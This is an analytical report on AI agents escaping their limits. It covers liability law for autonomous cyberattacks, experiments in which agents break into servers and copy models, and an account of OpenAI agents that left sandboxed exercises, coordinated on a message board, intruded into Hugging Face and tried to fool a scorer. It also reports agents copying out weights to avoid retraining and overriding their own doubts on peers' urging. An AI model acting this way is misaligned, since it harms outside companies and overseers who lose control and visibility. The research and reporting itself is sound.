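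The ICRC is more tentative about cyber operations than about weapons. Its July working paper, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), notes that some AI tools can now handle complex tasks at every stage of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to causing the final effects. State operators and civilian hackers are both using AI in their operations, and the ICRC fears that this will lead to more indiscriminate attacks and more damage to critical civilian infrastructure. It asks states to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber tools or whether additional limits are needed, but it doesn't propose a ban.

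### When the program makes the choices

All these duties fall on people, but an autonomous program can make a long series of its own decisions between a person's act and the harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines one legal consequence of this. Civilians are protected from attack in war except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the paper examines whether a civilian who launches an autonomous cyberattack takes a direct part. This question concerns whether the enemy may lawfully attack that person, not who should pay for the damage.

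Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian's act is connected to the harm if it causes the harm in one step, as pulling a trigger does, or if it is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that causes the harm. The second test covers everyone in the team behind a drone strike. Making or paying for weapons is too indirect to meet either test.

Saito and colleagues imagine a civilian who tells a group of AI agents to attack the network of a Russian military logistics company, starts them and walks away. Over the next hours or days, the agents choose which weaknesses to exploit, the methods and the timing. The harm is many steps removed from the civilian's act. The act also isn't part of a coordinated operation, because nobody else took part and most of the plan didn't exist when the civilian started the agents. The guidance would therefore put the civilian in the same category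 as a worker in a weapons factory. Saito and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule, since the civilian deliberately started an attack.

They think a worm's author would still count as a direct participant, because the worm carries out decisions its author wrote into it. They rank instructions by how much the person giving them decides at the start, to show how an AI agent differs from a worm.

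| Level | What the person settles | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing of substance |
| 2 | Target and general type of method | The particular technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A class of targets or a defined scope | Targets within it and the methods |
| 5 | An objective | Targets, methods and execution |

Saito and colleagues think applying the existing test is straightforward at levels 1 and 2, open to dispute but still manageable at levels 3 and 4, and unworkable at level 5.

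The contrast with worms is real, but the paper overstates it. Morris wrote the rule that governed repeat infections without understanding what it would do, so he didn't really decide to overload the computer at Utah. The civilian in the paper's example made the most important decision by naming the company to attack. The paper puts this case at level 5, but an instruction to attack one named company looks closer to level 4. The gap in the law is probably narrower than the paper suggests. It is probably most serious when someone gives an agent a broad objective and lets it find the victims.

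People who are protected from attack must still obey the law. The ICRC's July paper stresses that civilian hackers must obey the law of war, and it quotes the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court as saying that anyone can commit a war crime by cyber means.

Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting AI agents should record the level of each instruction. They admit this would miss anyone who runs agents on a private computer, and that a user could split up a broad instruction to make it look specific. Recording would work better for businesses that use hosted services and have no reason to hide what they asked for. The records could also help in peacetime, when the usual question is whether the company that started the agent has to pay.

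### Peacetime: when a company's agent harms a stranger

Liability under computer-misuse laws depends mostly on what a person intended or knew. To convict Morris under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

A company may lack that intention if its agent breaks into another firm's systems while working on something else. According to OpenAI, no human directed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, so the company seems to have lacked the intention that made Morris guilty. A company could have that intention if its managers learned of an intrusion and let the agents continue.

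The American Act also allows some victims to sue, but not for negligent software design. That exclusion is a serious obstacle, because a victim would most naturally complain about careless design after an agent escaped its limits.

Victims can still sue under the ordinary law of negligence. They would generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. They wouldn't have to prove that it intended the harm. The difficult part is deciding what counts as reasonable care for a new kind of program, though each publicised incident makes it harder for the next company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

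People who depend on the damaged system often have a weaker legal claim than its owner. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the claimant has suffered no injury or property damage. A firm that loses a day's sales because an agent disabled its supplier's server might therefore get nothing, even if everyone agrees that the agent caused the loss.

LawAI, a research institute that has advised Congress on the subject, expects existing liability law to work well in some respects, but thinks AI could lead courts to penalise the wrong people or leave victims uncompensated in others. Courts may also be slow to adapt because they can decide only the cases in front of them.

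The European Union revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, but they compensate individuals, not companies. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. Part of the debate is about who should be responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before it is on the market.

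#### American proposals

Several American proposals would make developers easier to sue. One is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable when a failure to take reasonable care causes harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill as bad for American AI and the economy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text has separate sections on developers and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use), and both concern harm to a "business or consumer".

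In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A month later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A company harmed by an agent it never bought or used would be such a third party.

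The sponsors of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of the act on 19 November 2026. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The outline provides for civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger protections.

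A discussion draft followed on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would address the main weakness of the computer-misuse laws, which is that a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody meant the agent to break in. If victims also didn't have to prove carelessness, they wouldn't have to argue about what counts as reasonable containment.

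A sensible law would divide the cost of harm between the developer and the customer according to what each controlled. There is a good case for making developers pay, since they can test a model and restrict it before strangers come into contact with it. But sometimes the customer is better placed to prevent the harm, as when they give the agent a vague goal and far more access than it needs. If the developer always paid, such customers would have little reason to be careful.

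The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Testing before internal deployment matters because an agent can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

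As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with no legal force. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly need to introduce it in the next one. Until it or a similar law passes, a company harmed by somebody else's agent has to rely mainly on negligence law. The company may also struggle to prove its case, because the defendant probably holds the records of what the agent did and what people had told it to do.

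## Experiments with AI agents that copy themselves or their instructions

Since the spring of 2026, a company whose AI agent spreads to strangers' computers has had a weak case for calling this unforeseeable. Between May and October, three research groups published tests in which AI agents set up working copies of a model on other machines. The researchers controlled all the machines and had started the agents for that purpose, so the tests mainly show what agents can do when somebody wants them to spread.

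An AI agent takes up much more storage than a computer worm. A complete copy needs the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), the software that runs the model and gives it tools, and the instructions it works from. The weights take up most of the space, and one model in the May tests came to about 119 gigabytes. The instructions may be no longer than a page, and they can spread without the rest if other agents read and follow them.

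An agent can copy a model only if it has access to the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on computers they control and let customers send requests, so an agent running on one of these *hosted* models normally cannot access the weights.

### Tests before 2026

RepliBench, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the skills an agent would need to copy itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided these into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on a computer and staying there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them. They concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the models could carry out many of the steps and were improving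 quickly. AISI thought the harm from a self-copying agent could range from the annoyance of a particularly bad spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

Scores on separate tasks are hard to turn into a forecast for the whole job. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete eight steps in a row only about 43 per cent of the time.

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process. They prompted 32 models to avoid being shut down, and 11 of the 32 copied themselves at least once. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70 per cent of its attempts. But Pan and colleagues gave that agent direct access to the target machine, so they did not test whether it could gain access on its own.

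### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could break into a server it had not been given access to, install a complete model there and get the copy to answer requests. Most runs used two isolated environments on one machine. One held the agent and the other held a website with a planted weakness. The table gives results for the first target. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

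| Model running the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

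The headline rates leave out the runs in which the model refused. That makes sense for measuring ability, but the last column is a better guide to what would happen if such an agent were released. The samples are also small. For Qwen3.6-27B, 16 successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 22 to 47 per cent.

The Claude and GPT models are hosted, so they couldn't copy their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Opus 4.6's result of 81 per cent therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one, which is worrying but isn't self-replication.

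The success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Nearly all of that improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but then mostly failed to move the weights or get the new copy running.

An outbreak requires copies that make further copies. Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B-A10B over three rounds, starting each new round from a machine that an agent had set up in the previous one. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19 per cent in the first round, 9 in the second and 6 in the third. The targets differed, so the decline doesn't prove that the copies were getting worse. At 6 per cent, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce another. With one attempt per round, the chance of succeeding in all three is about one in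 a thousand.

The agents also had help in most of those rounds, because the researchers' software launched each new attack. In a separate test, the researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, gave one instruction to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, and left it alone. It reached the other three machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, through a different weakness each time, and each copy started the next. The researchers then ended the experiment. One completed chain shows that an agent can spread this way, but it isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

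Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness, had no defences such as intrusion detection, and kept login details where real web applications rarely leave them. The agents also did not have to search for a machine to attack. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find servers that it could reach and break into and that had processors powerful enough to run the model. The researchers think this search is probably the main obstacle to spread, but they did not test it.

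### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues tested whether an AI-driven worm could spread through a mixed network without being given the machines' weaknesses beforehand. Their isolated virtual network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all with common real-world vulnerabilities. The worm used one open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most AI models need. The team hasn't named the model but says on its website that anyone can download it, Scientific American reports.

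The experiment ran 15 times, for seven days each, with no human direction. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

It spread to 62 per cent of the network. The paper also gives the share it broke into as 73.8 per cent, but that appears to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. Dividing by the 33 machines gives 70 per cent, a small difference that doesn't alter the finding.

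The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended. A worm that can use an advisory within days would leave owners much less time to patch than the two months they had before WannaCry.

The worm spread more slowly than earlier worms. It grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every day and a half on average, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Growth may have been faster than this average at the start, because a network of 33 machines soon has few left to infect.

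Guan and colleagues built limits into the worm to contain it and chose not to improve its ability to hide. Somebody attacking real companies would leave out the limits and make the worm better at hiding. But the attacker would face machines with no weakness the worm could use, whereas the researchers deliberately put weaknesses into this network.

### What Anthropic measured and what it forecast

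On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned that small models "may be months away" from copying themselves across cheap household devices like smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

In the document's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a thousand-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

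The main test used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, directed the copying. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out two limits that Anthropic acknowledged. First, the imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Second, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the devices were too small for it, and it installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on them. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread, so the test did not produce what the warning describes, a replicator with no central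 off switch. Anthropic doesn't claim that it did. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the line "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" from the document.

Zhou and Freeman report that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and think that small self-copying models may be possible soon after. They expect the number of copies of such a program to double over days. Landymore (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* that they also predict a future "awash with agents", some of them outside human control.

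Even if the forecast about small models proves right, a small model that equalled GLM-5.2 would only have shown that it can spread among devices anyone can get into. GLM-5.2 had a proper server, but the small model would then have to direct its own spread from hardware like the TV boxes, where working through a few pages of error messages could take hours.

The researchers also estimated the computing power of a large outbreak. Kimwolf, an existing network of hijacked devices, once had more than two million. In groups of 15, these could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output that 华尔街见闻 gives as 80,000 tokens a second, or roughly the work of 40 high-end AI chips. At the measured 0.39 tokens a second, the total would be only 52,000, so the estimate is apparently based on somewhat faster groups. Either way, the network would do the work of only a few dozen such chips,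 and the danger would come from the difficulty of finding and cleaning all the devices.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. He is right about self-replication, because the model doing the work never copied itself, and an open connection isn't much of a test of hacking. His objection about agency is weaker, because although the researchers supplied the goal, the models worked out for themselves how to install software on unfamiliar hardware, where ordinary automated installation tends to fail. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to the Dispute Index, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the document as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

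Saxton tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on the cheap computer that runs part of his house. He allowed it to control three devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. One evening's test of one tiny model is weak evidence, but it illustrates the sort of mistake that has so far kept small models from completing long tasks.

### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

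Text can spread among AI agents like a chain letter if each agent that reads a message treats it as an instruction and passes it on. This doesn't involve copying model weights or installing a new program on any machine. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a self-copying prompt that spread between AI email assistants.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that self-replicating instructions had appeared in simulated environments, where an agent's actions get imitation results and change nothing real. The company reported no impact outside those simulated actions. That is reassuring about the harm, but it doesn't show that the instructions would have been harmless with real tools, because the simulation would have contained them however well they spread. In the July intrusion into Hugging Face, agents had already recruited one another without any experimenter planning it.

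The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that could spread without copying a model's weights, which are large and hard for current models to take. Such an agent could install its instructions and memory on another machine and keep sending requests to a hosted model. This scenario is hypothetical, not a test result, but it suggests that the size of the weights offers less protection than it seems to.

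Instructions that spread between agents can be easier to stop than agents that copy themselves. If every agent that obeys the instructions runs on a hosted model, the provider can filter the text or close the accounts. But the provider has to recognise the text first, and agents might reword it each time they pass it on.

### Would an agent copy itself unasked?

Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from the inclination to do so, and their experiments measure only ability. On inclination, they cite AISI, which saw success on its replication tests rise from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025 but observed no spontaneous attempts.

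However, some situations can lead models to copy themselves. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which over half the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Pan and colleagues' prompt about avoiding shutdown also gave the models a reason to copy themselves.

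SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to move a shared program to another programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another even though they faced no threat of shutdown or retraining. The agents spread a program rather than copies of the model. This is probably the most relevant of these results for a business that uses agents, because conflicting orders about shared work are common and nobody would expect them to lead to a worm.

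### Which of the old limits weaken

A fixed program such as Code Red fails on an unfamiliar system, so variety among the computers on a network protects some of them. The results from the 33-machine network suggest that variety protects less against an adaptive worm, which can look for another way in when its first attempt fails. The number of vulnerable machines in the growth equation would then be larger, and nobody could work it out in advance by counting the computers that lack a particular patch.

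Patching still helps against the worm that Guan and colleagues built, but an administrator would have to fix every weakness the model might find, including configuration mistakes on each machine.

Providers also lose some control when a worm runs its own model. A company that hosts a model can refuse a worm's requests or close its account, but Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on machines it had captured. Infected devices too small to run the model still relied on captured machines with GPUs. Cleaning the GPU machines first would leave the smaller devices with nothing to direct them, at least until they found another such machine. How much that helps depends on how many GPU machines the network has.

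Most of the successful copies in Air and colleagues' tests carried their own weights and needed no outside connection after the transfer. Someone building such an agent could still include a web-address check like WannaCry's, but defenders couldn't count on finding one.

A model's refusal to carry out an attack is a limit that no earlier worm had, but it was unreliable. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse. Like Stuxnet's expiry date, refusal works as a restraint only if the person releasing the program wants to keep it.

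The clearest remaining obstacle is the size of the models. Copying even 119 gigabytes would take over two and a half hours on a connection of 100 megabits a second. Watkins, a security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, and that self-replication by a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest, isn't currently feasible. Watkins worries more about criminals using agents to speed up the attacks they already carry out.

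Air and colleagues reply in effect that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Watkins's argument and this reply seem right for different places. A huge transfer would stand out in an accountant's office but not in a data centre that moves models all day, and the suitable processors are in data centres. Watkins's argument about Mythos also doesn't cover the smaller models in these tests, some of which need only one GPU. Air and colleagues put the time for each copy at 30 to 60 minutes, so defenders who are watching would have far longer to respond than they had with Slammer.

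### From a test network to the internet

A laboratory network can't show how common suitable targets are outside it. Researchers choose how many of its machines have weaknesses, and that choice largely determines how far a worm spreads. A worm that took over most of a test network might have a reproduction number below one on the internet, where it would spend much of its time on machines it couldn't enter or use.

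*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies people who use AI to write worms like WannaCry. It identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and need no action by the user. None of the replication tests required such an exploit. Their targets had common or deliberately simple weaknesses, so success against them is weak evidence of whether an agent could produce the kind of exploit that let WannaCry spread worldwide.

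An adaptive worm may not need such an exploit, because it can combine many ordinary weaknesses. But it would still have to get into each organisation from outside, and the 33-machine experiment is better evidence of how a worm spreads once inside than of how it gets in. Even spread within one organisation could be serious, as it was when NotPetya spread through company networks.

Halstead and Righetti also asked a small group of experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, so the figures are useful mainly for their order of magnitude. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031,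 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both answers predate Mythos, which is much better than earlier models at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now think the dates look conservative.

The tests show even less about effects than about spread, because no hospital appointments, wind turbines or customers depended on the 33 machines. Thousands of copies of a large model moving between company networks might cause congestion, as Slammer did, but a virtual network with no other users can't show who would lose their connection.

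## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents reached systems that other people depended on. OpenAI had given the agents security exercises to solve in isolation, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face instead. Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's reports and the investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, all published on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

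The exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. That software was the agent's only target. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

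### Two months of early signs

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they all shared OpenAI's internal package service. On 8 May, during training, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the service asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service.

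OpenAI missed several chances to stop the intrusion. It acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

On 4 July, the load from the agents' traffic alone knocked out the package service, much as the Morris worm's load had caused outages. Responders then discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' messages. The leaders handling the outage didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen the message board a week earlier. The tests resumed on 7 July.

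### What the agents reached

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 9 | An agent takes control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posts them on the board |
| 11 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems in the early morning and run their own commands there in the afternoon |
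| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of connected servers) at Hugging Face |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster; a security alert prompts an investigation |
| 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

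The application on Modal ran a related security test, and the agent that broke into it was looking for a solution to its own task. It found nothing useful, but the agents kept the application as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal says nobody breached its own platform. The agents also stored material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets for the site's users. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. On 13 July they altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached a release.

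The known damage was limited. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, as of July, Hugging Face had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or software, but was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. An altered model or program could have caused much wider harm, because people download these from Hugging Face and run them elsewhere.

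OpenAI did not stop the attack. Around 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

OpenAI did not know for another week that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its data. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. Investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

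### How recruitment worked

The agents recruited one another by posting information and requests, and OpenAI kept starting new agents that could read them.

Agents were most likely to look for help when they had tasks they couldn't solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent of the test. Tasks from this group made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. On these figures, a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

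Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI's models rarely gave up, and their training may have encouraged them to look for ways around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

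The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked the others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The number of agents taking part had doubled about every half hour on average, slightly faster than Code Red spread. Growth then slowed, and three hours later the number of agents had reached only 76.

The comparison with a worm is loose, because each copy of a worm has to find its next victim, while the agents found the board themselves as they searched the package service. A single message could draw in any number of agents, even after the agent that wrote it had stopped running, so the reproduction number is a poor measure of this kind of spread. The number of agents that could join also depended on OpenAI, which launched tens of thousands, including new batches on 10 and 11 July. Only about 1,200 of them had used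 the board by the end of 13 July, but they sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents also passed on unfinished work. When the agent that started the board was running low on the reasoning OpenAI allowed it, it gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger reasoning budget. The new agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

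The attack on Hugging Face grew quickly once one agent had shown that it could get confidential data out. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The attackers numbered about 700, or 58 per cent of the agents that ever used the board, a lower share partly because the agents weren't all running at the same time.

Direct orders explain only some of this recruitment. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. The model labelled 97 as interested in the program that would score their work, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers didn't check the labels closely, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most agents joined because others had already opened a promising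 route.

Deleting the messages during the rebuild did little to stop recruitment, because the agents had a new board within two days. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed. OpenAI believes that agents learned to look for collaborators in training where teamwork was allowed, and kept doing so where it wasn't. If so, the habit was stored in the model's weights, and deleting the messages would not have removed it.

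Material that agents left behind could also help later agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material from the earlier attack in the package service and used it to regain administrator control of the service. The first agents had been stopped, but what they had learned remained in systems that later agents could read.

### Doubts and refusals

OpenAI kept the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Under their instructions, they could use only the specified weakness and would fail if they used any other approach.

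Messages from other agents often overrode these doubts. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent wanted to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but paused after noting that its instructions covered only the exercise. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent continued, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

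Agents also persuaded one another to risk their own tasks. The coordinator had recruiters look for agents that were nearly out of budget and ask them to try experiments that might end their runs. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice its run. An agent concerned only with its own score would have had little reason to agree, although this one had already concluded that its chance of passing might be close to zero.

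Some agents refused, including one that read about the break-in on the board and wrote that it was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's servers and decided not to, but kept investigating with stolen credentials. One agent asked the others for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first complied. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

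The agents rejected a polite email but went on breaking into a company. They evidently had some limits, but these didn't depend on how serious the harm was. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely restricted what the agents did.

No agent is known to have alerted a human. The investigators found three to six that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

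The refusals show that an AI agent can sometimes stop itself, but refusal is weak protection when many agents run at once. If each of 500 agents independently had a 99 per cent chance of refusing, a far higher rate than these agents showed, the chance that at least one would go ahead would still be above 99 per cent. Once one agent had found a way in and posted it, the others didn't have to find it again.

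### An attack that gained nothing

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected, which OpenAI concludes they did "for no improvement on evaluation score".

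The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Using AI-assisted analysis, Wijk and colleagues classed this as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents that joined in the busiest hour, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30 per cent. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to separate.

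An agent searching for answers can stop once it has them, but an agent trying to fool a check that doesn't exist can keep going until its budget runs out. Hugging Face also couldn't have foreseen the danger by asking what it held that an ExploitGym agent needed, because these agents didn't need anything from it.

### The German programmers' wiki

Nine days after the reports came out, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over part of a public website. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter report that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. From May onwards, the agents had used it to share ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. About half the names they signed with suggested a link to OpenAI.

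Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. An edit and a message may not be the same thing, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. The number of names isn't a reliable count of agents, since the agents chose their own names and each could have used more than one.

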